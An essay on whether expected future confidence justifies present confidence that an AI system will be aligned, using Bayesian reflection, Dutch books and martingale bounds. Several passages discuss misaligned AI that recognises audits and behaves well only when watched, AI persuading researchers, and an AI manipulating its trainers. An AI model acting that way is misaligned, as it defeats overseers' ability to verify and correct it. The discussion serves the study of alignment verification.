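# When to Defer Now to Your Expected Future Views on AI Alignment

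## The question and the terms it needs

Bayesian epistemology is the branch of philosophy that treats belief as a matter of degree and studies how confident a person should be in a claim, given her evidence. One of its open problems is whether expecting to become much more confident of something later gives a person a reason to be more confident of it now. The problem matters in practice for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what people legitimately intend, because people in the field have to plan around systems that nobody has built yet.

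Suppose a researcher works at a laboratory that plans to hand its alignment research to an AI system in two years. Claim A is that this system will be aligned. The researcher gives claim A a probability of 0.4 today, and she thinks there is an 80% chance that she will give it 0.95 in two years. Should she raise her probability towards 0.95 now?

The case for moving is that her later self will have seen two more years of experiments, and people ordinarily defer to someone who knows more. The reflection principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984, makes this a general rule: supposing that your later credence in a claim will be r, your present credence in it should be r. But the example doesn't specify how the researcher will reach 0.95. She may reach it through tests that a misaligned system would have failed, because everyone around her has reached it, or because the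 AI systems that helped with the research were good at convincing people.

### Credence, evidence and expectation

A credence is a person's confidence in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Credences in mutually exclusive possibilities that cover every case must add up to 1, so a researcher with credence 0.4 in claim A must have credence 0.6 that A is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* connects credences with action through betting. At a credence of 0.4, $40 is an acceptable price for a ticket that pays $100 if A is true. This gives the number a meaning beyond a feeling, though the connection is loose, since a person who hates gambling may refuse the ticket at any price.

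Suppose now that the laboratory will audit the system shortly before the handover. The researcher thinks an aligned system would pass the audit with probability 0.9 and a misaligned one with probability 0.5. Her credences then divide like this:

| | System passes | System fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is true | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| A is false | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Total | 0.66 | 0.34 | 1.00 |

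Her conditional credence in A given a pass is her credence in A on the supposition that the system passes. To find it, she divides her credence that A is true and the system passes by her credence that the system passes, which gives 0.36 / 0.66, or about 0.55. Her conditional credence in A given a fail is 0.04 / 0.34, or about 0.12.

Conditionalization is the rule that she should adopt these numbers when the result comes in. If the system passes, she sets everything in the "fails" column to zero and multiplies the remaining numbers by one common factor so that they add up to 1. Her credence in A rises from 0.40 to 0.55. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) adds the condition that she must update on everything she learned. If she also learned that the laboratory ran the audit six times and reported the one pass, she should not conditionalize on "the system passed" alone.

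An expected value is an average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. Before the audit, the researcher's expected later credence in A is 0.66 × 0.55 + 0.34 × 0.12, which with unrounded figures is exactly 0.40, her current credence. She thinks her confidence will probably rise, but she has no reason to raise it beforehand, because the less likely fall would be larger.

The running example does not balance in this way. An 80% chance of 0.95 contributes 0.76 to the average, so even if her credence fell to zero in every other case, her expected later credence would be 0.76, nearly twice her present 0.4. Someone who starts at 0.4 and plans to conditionalize on what she finds cannot coherently make that forecast, however good the audit is. Either 0.4 is too low, the 80% forecast is too high, or she expects something other than evidence to cause some of the change.

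### What "aligned" means, and how anyone could tell

In claim A, a system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers and users legitimately intend, even when nobody is watching it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that the literature has many definitions of alignment, some of them incompatible. A common one covers an AI's goals, values and behaviour, but scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals, if any, today's leading systems have, so in practice research deals only with behaviour. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) finds that confusion also arises because people often differ over what they are trying to align. Some mean a system that carries out users' tasks, others mean the observable outputs of a language model, and others mean a general system that must combine many narrow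 skills to pursue one goal.

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines alignment as a "propensity" to use capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Alignment is hard to verify largely because a propensity covers what a system would do in situations it has never met, including ones where it could misbehave unseen, and nobody can observe all of those. Outcomes do not settle whether a system is aligned either. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that an aligned system may cause harm by accident, while a misaligned one may happen to cause none.

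The remaining evidence is indirect, and most of it comes from tests of behaviour. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, describes the usual design. Researchers give a model a goal and access to tools or sensitive information, then introduce a conflicting instruction, a threat of shutdown or an opportunity to escape oversight, and watch what it does. Such tests are less reliable if the model can detect them. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for the expert report, some models can now distinguish evaluations from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

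*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines two hypotheses about a system as equivalent under a test if they give the same probability to every result the tester could see. No rule based only on behaviour in the test can choose between equivalent hypotheses, even if the two kinds of system would act quite differently elsewhere. When a system's behaviour can depend on signs that it is being tested, a pass shows only that the system complies under test conditions, as aligned systems do and some that are not aligned also do.

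The audit shows how much this can matter. The researcher might split her 0.6 for "misaligned" equally between clumsy systems, which pass with probability 0.1, and systems that recognise the audit, which pass with probability 0.9, just as an aligned system would. A misaligned system's overall chance of passing is still 0.5, so one pass again raises her credence in A to 0.55. If the laboratory repeats the audit with independent results and the system passes every time, the clumsy systems drop out of consideration, while the aligned and audit-aware ones keep their ratio of 4 to 3. Her credence in A climbs towards 4/7, about 0.57, and can never exceed it. On these assumptions, more passes on this kind of audit will not take her to 0.95. To get there, she needs evidence that an aligned system and an audit-aware one would produce at different rates.

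Tests still catch failures, and Santos-Grueiro treats passing them as necessary but insufficient evidence of alignment. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, are more hopeful about testing. They show that independent evaluation can give rigorous evidence about a collection of specific requirements, and how much evaluation that takes. They leave open whether success on those requirements extends to requirements the system has not encountered, and claim A depends on whether it does.

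The other main source of evidence is the inside of the model. Interpretability research tries to understand a model's inner workings, including why it produced a particular output. Santos-Grueiro argues that separating hypotheses that behaviour cannot distinguish would require this sort of information, beyond inputs and outputs. This evidence is still indirect, because a researcher who finds a pattern of activity inside a model has to infer what the pattern does, and no known method directly shows whether the whole system is aligned.

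### Predicting, adopting, acting and waiting

The researcher's 80% is a credence about her own mind in two years, while her 0.4 is a credence about an AI system. She can be right about what she will believe, and that may still have no bearing on what she should believe about the system now. Briggs gives an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a drug called LSQ makes people 0.99 confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is certain to take LSQ tonight should predict that she will have that credence, but she should not adopt it, because taking the drug is no evidence that she can fly. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more ordinary example in a 2023 essay on how worry about AI changes over time. A person with a phobia of flying knows that once aboard she will think a crash much more likely, but this gives her no reason to think so at home.

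But a predicted belief sometimes does bear on the present one, and it can be hard to say when. Briggs describes a scientist who has what looks like strong evidence for a discovery, but who knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, with good reason. Briggs advises her to stand by the hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives, because expecting evidence is different from possessing it. That is right about the particular observations, which she has not made, but it seems to dismiss the track record too quickly. If she knows that most such discoveries fail, she has a reason to doubt hers now. Similarly, although an alignment researcher can't use the results of experiments nobody has run, she can use whatever she already knows that makes her expect those results.

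Adopting every belief one expects to hold later would also have strange effects. In *Legitimate Deliberation*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski imagines an AI that fully endorses its future opinions, however it comes to hold them. If it could manipulate its trainers into approving of the manipulation, it would already count that approval as correct. Demski proposes that the AI endorse only some of its later beliefs, depending on how it expects to arrive at them.

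Deciding whether to act depends on the stakes as well as on the credence. Suppose the laboratory could sign a binding contract for the handover today. Signing scores +10 if the system turns out to be aligned and −30 if it does not, and not signing scores 0. At a credence of 0.4, the expected value of signing is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 30 = −14. At 0.95 it is +8. The two options are equal at 0.75, so a researcher who moved from 0.4 only as far as her expected later credence of 0.76 would already slightly favour signing. A researcher who stays at 0.4 should not sign, but she can still prepare for a handover, for example by training staff or drafting procedures, because a 40% chance of needing them is enough to justify the work.

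She can also wait, leaving the contract unsigned at 0.4 and signing it in two years at 0.95. This is consistent, and she doesn't have to adopt any of that later confidence in the meantime. *Legitimate Deliberation* separates acting, preparing and waiting with a case in which an AI can foresee on Tuesday what its overseers will tell it on Wednesday. If they will say that it should have shut down on Tuesday, it shuts down at once. If they will say "shut down now", meaning Wednesday, it prepares on Tuesday and keeps running until they give the order. The AI trusts its overseers completely in both versions, but it acts differently on Tuesday. Waiting still raises the question of trust because it leaves the decision to her later self, and a researcher who expects somebody to talk her into 0.95 has reason to worry about what that self will sign.

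### Holding the claim fixed

A later credence can guide a present one only if both concern the same claim. Ordinary sentences about AI make this easy to get wrong. If the researcher says "Our AI is aligned" today and again in two years, she is talking about two different systems. The date meant by "in two years" also changes, from December 2028 if she says it in December 2026 to December 2029 if she says it a year later. Claim A must always refer to the same handover and the same system.

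Carlsmith's essay uses an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which a driver plans a long trip for three in the afternoon and thinks there is a small chance that it will be cancelled. Her credence in "I will get in a car accident today" rises gradually as three o'clock approaches and the trip stays on, then falls during the drive as less time in the car remains. Her credence changes, but the claim is the same all day. "I will have an accident within the next hour" makes a new claim every hour. At noon the driver can be almost certain that this sentence is false, and know that she will be less certain of that at three, without having any reason to change her noon credence.

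Confidence about AI can rise in the second way without anyone learning anything that bears on the present. The researcher may give today's system a 0.2 chance of being aligned and expect to give its successor 0.95, because people will do a great deal of work in between. That work is a reason to trust the successor more, but not today's system, which will not have benefited from it, so a laboratory would be mistaken to relax its precautions around the present model on these grounds. The prospect of the work also doesn't justify raising her credence in claim A above 0.4. She already knows that people will do it, so her 0.4 should take it into account, along with the effect of the laboratory's own choices on whether A comes true. Learning how the work went could later justify changing her credence.

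The meaning of "aligned" can also drift. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* notes that "intention" can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or a result the user would have endorsed. This ambiguity makes it easy to reconstruct afterwards what people "really" intended, so the paper asks for targets that people fix beforehand. Over two years, researchers who can measure only behaviour may also start to use "aligned" for systems that behave well in the available tests. If the researcher's future 0.95 is confidence in that weaker claim, it can be justified and still give her no reason to change her confidence in claim A, which includes what the system does when nobody is watching.

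## The reflection principle and the arguments for it

Write Cr0 for a person's credences today and Cr1 for her credences at some later date, and read the vertical bar as "on the supposition that". In symbols, van Fraassen's principle is then:

Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r) = r

For the researcher, r is 0.95. Briggs describes people who satisfy the principle as treating their future selves as experts, which here means they would adopt the future self's credence if they learned it. The researcher only thinks it likely that her future credence will be 0.95, so the principle does not require her to adopt that credence today, but it does limit what her credence today can be.

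### The martingale property

By the ordinary rules of probability, her credence in A is a weighted average. For each credence r that she might have later, she takes her credence in A on the supposition that she will have it, multiplies by her credence that she will, and adds up the results. If she satisfies reflection, the first factor is always r itself, so:

Cr0(A) = the sum, over every possible r, of r × Cr0(Cr1(A) = r)

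Her present credence therefore equals her expected later credence. This is the martingale property, which held in the audit example.

A person's expected later credence can equal her current credence even if reflection fails. Suppose she has credence 0.5 in a claim and expects to move to 0.8 or 0.2, with equal chances, but believes that she tends to overreact. Her credence in the claim is 0.6 if she supposes that she will reach 0.8, and 0.4 if she supposes that she will fall to 0.2. Her expected later credence is still 0.5, but reflection fails because she doesn't fully defer to either of the credences she may come to hold.

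The researcher's numbers fail both tests. They also limit how much she can trust her future confidence. Her credence in A is 0.4, so her credence that A is true and that she will be at 0.95 can be at most 0.4. Dividing by the 0.8 chance that she will be at 0.95 gives 0.5, which is the highest credence she can have in A on the supposition that she reaches 0.95. It equals 0.5 only if she is sure that A is false in every case where she doesn't reach 0.95. She therefore already thinks that if she becomes that confident in A, she is at least as likely to be wrong as right.

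### Why someone who expects to learn well satisfies it

Reflection follows from the probability rules for anyone who is certain of two things, that whatever she learns will be true and that she will conditionalize on it. Suppose the researcher expects exactly one of three results from an outside review of the system:

| Result | Credence that it will occur | Credence in A given the result |
|---|---|---|
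| First | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.2 |

If she is certain that she will conditionalize and won't mistake one result for another, then she is certain that her later credence will be 0.6 after either of the first two results and 0.2 after the third. Her credence that she will be at 0.6 is therefore her credence that one of the first two results will occur, which is 0.5. Her credence that one of those results will occur and A is true is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.3. So her credence in A, on the supposition that she will be at 0.6, is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Briggs's general proof has the same steps. She already has credence r in A conditional on each result that would lead her to a later credence of r, so her credence in A conditional on getting one of those results is a weighted average of numbers that all equal r, and is therefore r.

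Both certainties matter. Suppose she thinks she has a one-in-five chance of misreading the third result as the first, whether or not A is true. She now has a 0.6 chance of ending up at 0.6, and a 0.32 chance of ending up there with A true, so her current credence in A, given that she ends up at 0.6, is only 0.53. Rescorla's *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* repeats Jonathan Weisberg's point that the derivation needs her to be certain beforehand that she will conditionalize, and certain that she will know her own credences when the time comes. A careful researcher who doubts her future care may therefore violate reflection even if she never updates badly.

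In *Diachronic Rationality*, Maher (1992) makes this connection a definition: to regard a future change of credence as learning is to satisfy reflection with respect to it. Learning in this sense need not involve new evidence. Someone who doesn't know the square root of 289 can expect to reach an answer by thinking, and trust that answer in advance. The definition also means that restricting reflection to changes a person regards as learning would not be a useful repair. Nobody could violate the restricted principle, so it could not help the researcher decide whether her move to 0.95 would be learning.

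### The Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each fair by a person's own credences but together lose her money whatever happens. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used Dutch books to argue that credences should obey the probability rules, and David Lewis extended the method to conditionalization by using bets made at different times. Van Fraassen's 1984 argument for reflection also uses bets made at different times. The statistician Michael Goldstein had published essentially the same argument a year earlier.

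The bookie needs to know the researcher's credences but nothing about the AI system. She gives an 0.8 chance to being at 0.95 in two years and, on that supposition, gives A the maximum of 0.5. The bookie offers her three bets:

1. Today she sells, for $0.50, a ticket that pays $1 if A is true. If her credence in two years is not 0.95, the sale is off and she returns the money.
2. Today she also sells, for $0.09, a ticket that pays $0.45 if her credence in two years is not 0.95.
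3. In two years, if her credence is 0.95, she buys a ticket for $0.95 that pays $1 if A is true.

The first price is fair because she gives A an even chance in the cases where the sale stands. The second is fair because a 0.2 chance of paying $0.45 is worth $0.09, and the third will be fair by the credence she has when she buys. Her gains and losses are:

| | At 0.95, A true | At 0.95, A false | Not at 0.95 |
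|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 | $0 |
| Bet 2 | +$0.09 | +$0.09 | −$0.36 |
| Bet 3 | +$0.05 | −$0.95 | no bet |
| Total | −$0.36 | −$0.36 | −$0.36 |

In the first bet she sells at 50 cents something that she will buy back at 95 in the third, so she loses 45 cents if she becomes confident. The second bet spreads that loss so that she loses 36 cents in every case. In general, the loss is the chance of reaching the later credence times the gap between that credence and her present credence conditional on reaching it, here 0.8 × (0.95 − 0.5). For a person who satisfies reflection, the gap is zero and so is the loss.

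### What the loss proves

The argument assumes that anyone who would accept such a set of bets has inconsistent beliefs. David Christensen denied this in 1991 for bets made at different times. If the researcher sells a ticket on A for 50 cents and a more confident colleague buys one for 95, together they lose 45 cents, but neither has made a mistake. Christensen thinks a person's earlier and later selves may likewise disagree without either being mistaken. Briggs finds this too permissive, because people use credences to reason and plan, which requires their earlier and later credences to fit together better than those of two strangers. That seems right. If any change were acceptable, the researcher could plan to become more confident in A whenever the system failed a test. But it doesn't follow that she must endorse every change she can foresee.

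Isaac Levi in 1987 and Maher in 1992 attacked a different premise, that she would take the bets. A bettor who looks ahead sees that she will lose 36 cents if she makes the first two bets, so she declines them, even though her credences make each bet fair on its own. Maher compares the third bet to a tax on winnings, which can give even someone who thinks rain is exactly as likely as not a good reason to refuse an even-money bet on it. If the bettor isn't sure that the bookie will offer the third bet, she may accept the first two, but then she is only taking a risk, because her loss is no longer certain.

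Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, replied that looking ahead does not protect her from the loss. Declining today doesn't stop the bookie from returning in two years, and if her credence is then 0.95, she will buy the third ticket anyway. By her present credences, that purchase has an expected value of 0.5 × $0.05 − 0.5 × $0.95 = −$0.45, and there is a 0.8 chance that she will make it, so declining today also has an expected value of −$0.36. If the bookie adds a cent to each deal, she prefers to accept them all because she collects more cents, even though she foresees the sure loss.

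Skyrms gave this proof for people who violate conditionalization, but the arithmetic is the same for the researcher as long as the bookie is willing to come back. I think the arithmetic shows where the 36 cents come from.

Her expected losses come only from the third bet, which she already rejects today. She could avoid them without changing her present credences by giving a friend control of her betting money for the period. So she has a reason to prevent the change, or to limit what her later self can do, but no reason yet to raise her credence of 0.4. Maher similarly concludes that expecting a change that violates reflection is not irrational, but that bringing one about often is, unless it provides a reward or information not otherwise available. Skyrms agrees that rationality does not require coherence no matter the consequences.

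### Incoherence and self-doubt

Briggs accepts that bets made at different times can reveal a fault, but argues that this particular set reveals what Briggs calls self-doubt rather than incoherence. A person who believes both that it is raining and that it is not is incoherent, because her beliefs cannot all be true. A person who believes that she has contradictory beliefs about the rain is self-doubting. That belief could be true, and she may have good evidence for it.

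To distinguish incoherence from self-doubt, Briggs takes the bets a person actually makes and works out what they would pay in other possible situations, including ones where her credences are different. She is incoherent if the bets lose in all of them, and self-doubting if they lose only where she has the credences that lead her to make them. If the researcher never reaches 0.95, she makes only the first two bets and loses 36 cents. But in a situation where she is at 0.95 and A is false, those two bets would gain her 59 cents. The guaranteed loss depends on her credences leading her to make a third bet when she reaches 0.95, so by this test she is self-doubting. Lewis's Dutch book against people who violate conditionalization does show incoherence, provided the person cannot be mistaken about what she learns. The bookie's last bet depends on what she learns, so under that condition the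 bets lose in every situation that counts.

The diagnosis fits the researcher well. Her 0.4 and her forecast together mean that she suspects her later self will overrate the evidence. Briggs sees nothing wrong with such a suspicion when there are grounds for it, such as an expected loss of memory or a drug that will distort her judgement. The test is less secure. Anna Mahtani raises an objection, which Rescorla endorses, about people who will be certain of their later credences and right about them. For these people, the test counts only situations in which the bets lose, so anyone among them who violates reflection fails it. But a person who will know exactly how confident a drug has made her is no more obliged to trust that confidence beforehand than someone who won't know.

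Rescorla challenges an assumption that both sides had mostly left unquestioned, that the bookie knows the researcher's credence without any possibility of error. The bookie needs this knowledge because he must offer the third bet exactly when her credence is 0.95. If he wrongly concludes that she has a different credence, he doesn't offer the bet, and she ends up with 59 cents when A is false. One could answer that she will know her own credence and that the bookie should know whatever she knows. Rescorla replies that people also misjudge their own confidence, like a defence lawyer who believes his client is guilty but has persuaded himself that he doesn't believe it.

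Rescorla then proves a more general result about cases where a person and her bookie become certain of the same thing, which may be false. The bookie can still guarantee her a loss if she updates by any rule other than conditionalization, but not if she conditionalizes and her credences obey the probability rules, even if she violates reflection. So in these cases the betting argument for conditionalization works and van Fraassen's argument for reflection fails, whatever bets are used, although the two arguments had seemed to succeed or fail together.

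The result removes the certainty of the loss more than its size. By the researcher's present credences, a bookie who overlooked her confidence one time in a hundred would still take nearly 36 cents from her on average. But that expected loss only reflects her present opinion that a ticket she will buy for 95 cents is worth 50. Someone who trusts her later confidence will say she undervalues the ticket now, while someone who distrusts it will say she will overpay, and the bets cannot settle who is right.

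### Commitment and the range of later opinions

Van Fraassen also gave an argument that does not depend on bets. In 1984 he compared stating a credence to making a commitment. A person who says "if I promise to marry you, I still might not do it" undermines her own promise. He thought a person does something similar if she says that A's probability would not be 0.95 even if she gave it 0.95 tomorrow.

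Maher accepts that a credence is a kind of commitment but thinks the argument compares distrust of a future credence to the wrong remark. Someone who finds A more probable than not is committed to choosing a prize she gets if A is true over the same prize if A is false, but the commitment covers only choices she makes now. If the researcher distrusts her future 0.95, she isn't predicting that she will act against her credences when she has them. Her attitude is closer to "I would be foolish to promise to marry you", which people can say without breaking any promise.

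In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, van Fraassen (1995) no longer wanted to rest the case on Dutch books, which he thought relied on too simple a model of decisions. He defended a general reflection principle, which also covers people without precise credences and requires a person's present opinion to lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may have later. His example is a weather forecaster who, at six in the evening, announces a 50% chance of rain, although under his own procedures every possible set of overnight data would bring the morning forecast below 20%. Listeners use the evening forecast as the best available estimate of the morning one, and his own methods show, without any appeal to bets, that it is too high.

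Applied only to credences, this principle looks much weaker than the original. The researcher's 0.4 satisfies it if she thinks she might end up either at 0.95 or somewhere at or below 0.4. But van Fraassen also applies it to expected values, and the original principle then follows for someone with precise credences, as the third bet shows. If she is at 0.95 in two years, she will value the bet at zero, because its price will be fair. Otherwise there will be no bet, which is also worth zero. Since every value she foresees is zero, the principle requires her to value the bet at zero now. But today she values it at −$0.36, and she would value it at zero only if her credence in A, supposing she reaches 0.95, were 0.95.

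Like the Dutch book argument, the derivation assumes that she will know her later credence. Rescorla notes that Richard Pettigrew has given a Dutch book argument for two general principles of this kind without assuming that anyone is infallible. Those principles compare present credences with possible later ones, but they do not specify what a person should think supposing that she will have a particular credence, so the original principle does not follow from them.

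Van Fraassen was aware that people can foresee being drugged or bewitched, and he answered such cases with a dilemma. Suppose a scientist who does not believe in materialism learns that a dietary deficiency causes the belief, and that she will have the deficiency for the next five years. If she will still be able to manage her opinions, van Fraassen thinks she should resolve to change her mind only for good reasons and to discount any new sympathy for materialism she notices in herself, rather than simply predict her conversion as she might predict grey hair. If the deficiency will be too strong for that, she will no longer be managing her opinions, and what she says then will not express opinions that the reflection principle covers.

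The first half of this is useful to the researcher. If she expects persuasive AI systems to move her to 0.95, she may be able to plan some resistance, and if the plan is credible she should lower her 80% forecast. Integrity then gives her a reason to change the forecast and keep her 0.4. The second half is harder to accept. A researcher who has absorbed her colleagues' confidence can still weigh evidence, defend her view and sign contracts, so it would be strange to say that she has no opinion about A. Maher raises a similar objection using the example of a driver who knows that after ten drinks she will feel sure she can drive safely. Hardly anyone believes that she would stop being herself. Van Fraassen concedes that such intermediate cases form a slippery slope, and that a person may even foresee giving in to an irrational belief that she could have resisted.

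He allows her to expect that she will sometimes be overconfident and sometimes underconfident, provided that she cannot foresee a net error in one direction. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock described such a person, "Rational Joe", who expects his overestimates and underestimates of the evidence to balance. Briggs objects that most people know of faults in themselves that don't balance, and would be unwise to imitate Joe.

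The disagreement continues. In *Reflection and conditionalization*, van Fraassen (2023) answers Rescorla by defending principles that Rescorla rejects. He bases his defense on the practical demands that people's credences and updating policies must meet, but grants that the new results are valuable for work between formal epistemology and theories of cognition. There is more agreement about the original principle. Spohn (2023) treats it as well known that the principle holds only under restrictions, and tries to state a fuller version by pairing it with a backward-looking principle.

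## How far confidence about AI may predictably change

Carlsmith's 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*, starts from a pattern he had noticed in other people and in himself. When a company releases a better AI model, many people who try it become much more worried that misaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity or its prospects. This makes sense if the model surprised them. But some of them had expected AI to improve about this fast, and Carlsmith thinks they should have been that worried already.

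He doesn't claim that people can never foresee which way they will change their minds. As with the audit, you can coherently think your confidence will probably rise, as long as a less likely but larger fall balances it.

### A future model and a waterfall

Carlsmith's main example concerns GPT-6, which was hypothetical when he wrote. A person thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". If it is, she would give catastrophe a 50% chance, and if it isn't, 10%. Her credence in catastrophe today should therefore be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%. But while the model is still years away, she may give catastrophe only a 20% chance if the model is scary smart, even though she would say 50% once she saw it. Her credence today would then be 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 18%.

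The numbers behind the 18% are consistent with each other. The mistake appears only when she compares them with what she will think later, and it can cost her money, as in the Dutch book. Suppose a ticket pays $100 in a catastrophe. Today she would gladly agree to sell it for $30 if the model proves scary smart, but by then she will value it at $50.

Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In a 2021 report, he estimated a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that people would have built the relevant kind of advanced AI by then. Together these figures implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI was built. But when he imagined facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant. Soon after publishing the report, he more than doubled his 5% estimate.

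Carlsmith thinks people should usually expect to move towards whatever they now believe, because evidence more often points towards the truth than away from it. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely should then usually expect to become calmer. Katja Grace gave him an exception. A woman in a boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will say so. She thinks a waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so her credence that she will die is 8%. There is an 80% chance that she will see no sign and her credence will rise to 10%, and a 20% chance that she will see the sign and it will drop to zero. She therefore expects to become more afraid of dying, even though she thinks she will probably survive.

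This works only if she can't hear how big the waterfall is until late, and it allows only a small rise in her confidence. If she passes where the sign would be and her confidence is now 50%, the missing sign can't be the reason, since she had expected it to be missing. Either something else about the river surprised her, or she had never really believed in the waterfall.

### The limit on growth

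According to Carlsmith, if you trust your later credences, you should give at most a 1/x chance that your credence in a claim will ever reach x times its present value. So you should never think it more than 50% likely that your credence will double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold.

Jean Ville proved the underlying theorem in 1939. He called it the theorem of gamblers' ruin, according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022). A gambler who starts with $1, bets at fair odds and tries to reach $10 has at most a one in ten chance of succeeding, however long she plays. A credence with the martingale property behaves like her money, because it can't fall below zero and its expected value never changes.

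The proof is short, and *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026), a paper on analysing neural data, sketches it. Call the present credence c. Suppose a person writes down her credence the first time it reaches xc and then stops keeping track. If it never gets there, she writes down the credence she has at the end. Stopping early doesn't change the average of what she writes, because at that moment her expected later credence is the one she already has. The average is therefore still c. The number is at least xc whenever she stopped early, and at least zero otherwise, so:

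c ≥ xc × (the chance of ever reaching xc)

Dividing both sides by xc gives the limit of 1/x.

A very low credence can have only a small chance of ever becoming substantial. Carlsmith mentions the philosopher David Thorstad, who once put the risk at one in five million. Anyone who holds that number and trusts her later self can allow at most a one-in-10,000 chance of ever reaching 0.2%. This limit applies directly only to rises. A credence of 10% can have a 60% chance of halving if it also has a 40% chance of rising to 17.5%. But when credence in a claim falls, credence in its negation rises, so someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe can give at most a 1% chance to ever being as low as 99%.

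For the researcher, the chance of ever reaching 0.95 is at most 0.4 / 0.95, or about 42%. She could reach that limit through a long run of uneventful evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, a blog essay, shows how slowly such evidence should change your credence. Suppose you give even odds to two theories, one that each new shipment of Western weapons to Ukraine has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear strike and the other that it has no chance. After three shipments without a strike, your credence in the dangerous theory should have fallen only to 48.5%.

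With the same numbers for the researcher's system, a misaligned system has a 2% chance of failing each of many independent checks, and an aligned system never fails one. She then needs 166 clean checks to raise her confidence that the system is aligned from 40% to 95%. Her chance of getting there is 42%, which combines the 40% chance that the system is aligned, and so certain to pass every check, with a 2% chance that it is misaligned but passes them all anyway (about 3.5% of the remaining 60%).

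### What the 80% forecast implies

Her own forecast is 80%, nearly twice the limit, which is why a later 0.95 can be worth at most 0.5 to her now. The more certain she is that she will become confident, the less that confidence can tell her:

| Chance she gives to reaching 0.95 | Highest present credence in A, supposing she reaches it |
|---|---|
| 42% | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.80 |
| 60% | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.50 |
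| 100% | 0.40 |

Even if she is sure to reach 0.95 whenever A is true, that accounts for only 0.4 of the 0.8 probability she gives to reaching it. The other 0.4 must come from cases where A is false, which have a total probability of 0.6. So she is predicting that if the system is misaligned, there is at least a two-in-three chance that she will be 95% confident it is aligned. If she trusted her later credence, that chance could be no higher than about 3.5%.

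She can ask what would make her so confident in a misaligned system. If she has a good answer, such as colleagues who all agree or tests that the system can recognise, she has reasons for her distrust and can keep her numbers. If two in three seems absurd to her, either the 0.4 is too low, as Carlsmith's 5% was, or the 80% is too high.

She can still expect to become more confident. An 80% chance of rising to 0.5 and a 20% chance of falling to zero average 0.4, which has the same structure as the waterfall case. The problem doesn't depend on the exact figures. If her confidence today were 0.5 and she forecast a 70% chance of reaching 0.9, the limit would be 56%, well below her forecast.

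Carlsmith warns against applying this arithmetic too strictly, especially to tiny probabilities. He imagines someone pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato. She says one in 10^50, then changes it to one in 10^40, and her questioner accuses her of an update she should have thought almost impossible. But she had no worked-out expectations about her future opinions, only a number she made up on demand. He also warns against clinging to old estimates for the sake of consistency. If in two years the researcher has excellent evidence for 0.95, she shouldn't hold back because her earlier 0.4 made that unlikely, since the 0.4 may have been a mistake.

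### When to trust the closer view

The limit applies to people who trust their later credences, and Carlsmith usually trusts his because his later self will have far more data. He also thinks that people can know a fact without taking it in, and that being close to what it describes helps them take it in. A journalist may have the right casualty count, but Carlsmith would trust the soldier on the ground to know what a casualty means. He thinks "superintelligence" is another word that people can use without taking in what it means.

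He applies the same rule when the later self is less worried. If he meets a very powerful system and finds it less frightening than he expected, he counts that as evidence that his earlier self was missing something. He once overheard a worried person say that they would accept empirical arguments for concern but only a priori arguments for comfort. He rejects this because deferring to one's later self only when that self is afraid would bias one's views toward worry.

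He makes an exception for a bias that a person knows about beforehand, such as a phobia of flying. He also describes how people become calm because they quickly get used to things, which should worry the researcher more than the phobia does. When a machine does something that once sounded alarming, they are still in the same apartment with the same back pain, and they find it hard to believe that this is what they were afraid of.

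After two years of daily work with a helpful AI system, the researcher will find it familiar whether or not it is aligned. This familiarity helps her judge claims about what the system can do, because using it directly tests its abilities. It helps much less with claim A, because she will mostly see the system behave well towards her, and a misaligned system that knows it is being watched would do that just as an aligned one would.

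### Testing whether beliefs move too much

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) provides a way to check people's changes of mind without knowing what they ought to have believed. It defines the uncertainty of a credence p as p(1 − p), which is greatest at 0.5 and zero at certainty, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in a credence over time. For anyone whose credences have the martingale property, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever the evidence is like. For a single step from p to q, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty simplifies to (2p − 1)(p − q). Before the step, the expected value of q is p, so the expected value of this expression is zero.

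If the researcher moves from 0.4 to 0.95 in one step, her movement is 0.55², or 0.3025. Her uncertainty falls from 0.24 to 0.0475, a reduction of 0.1925. Her movement exceeds that reduction by 0.11.

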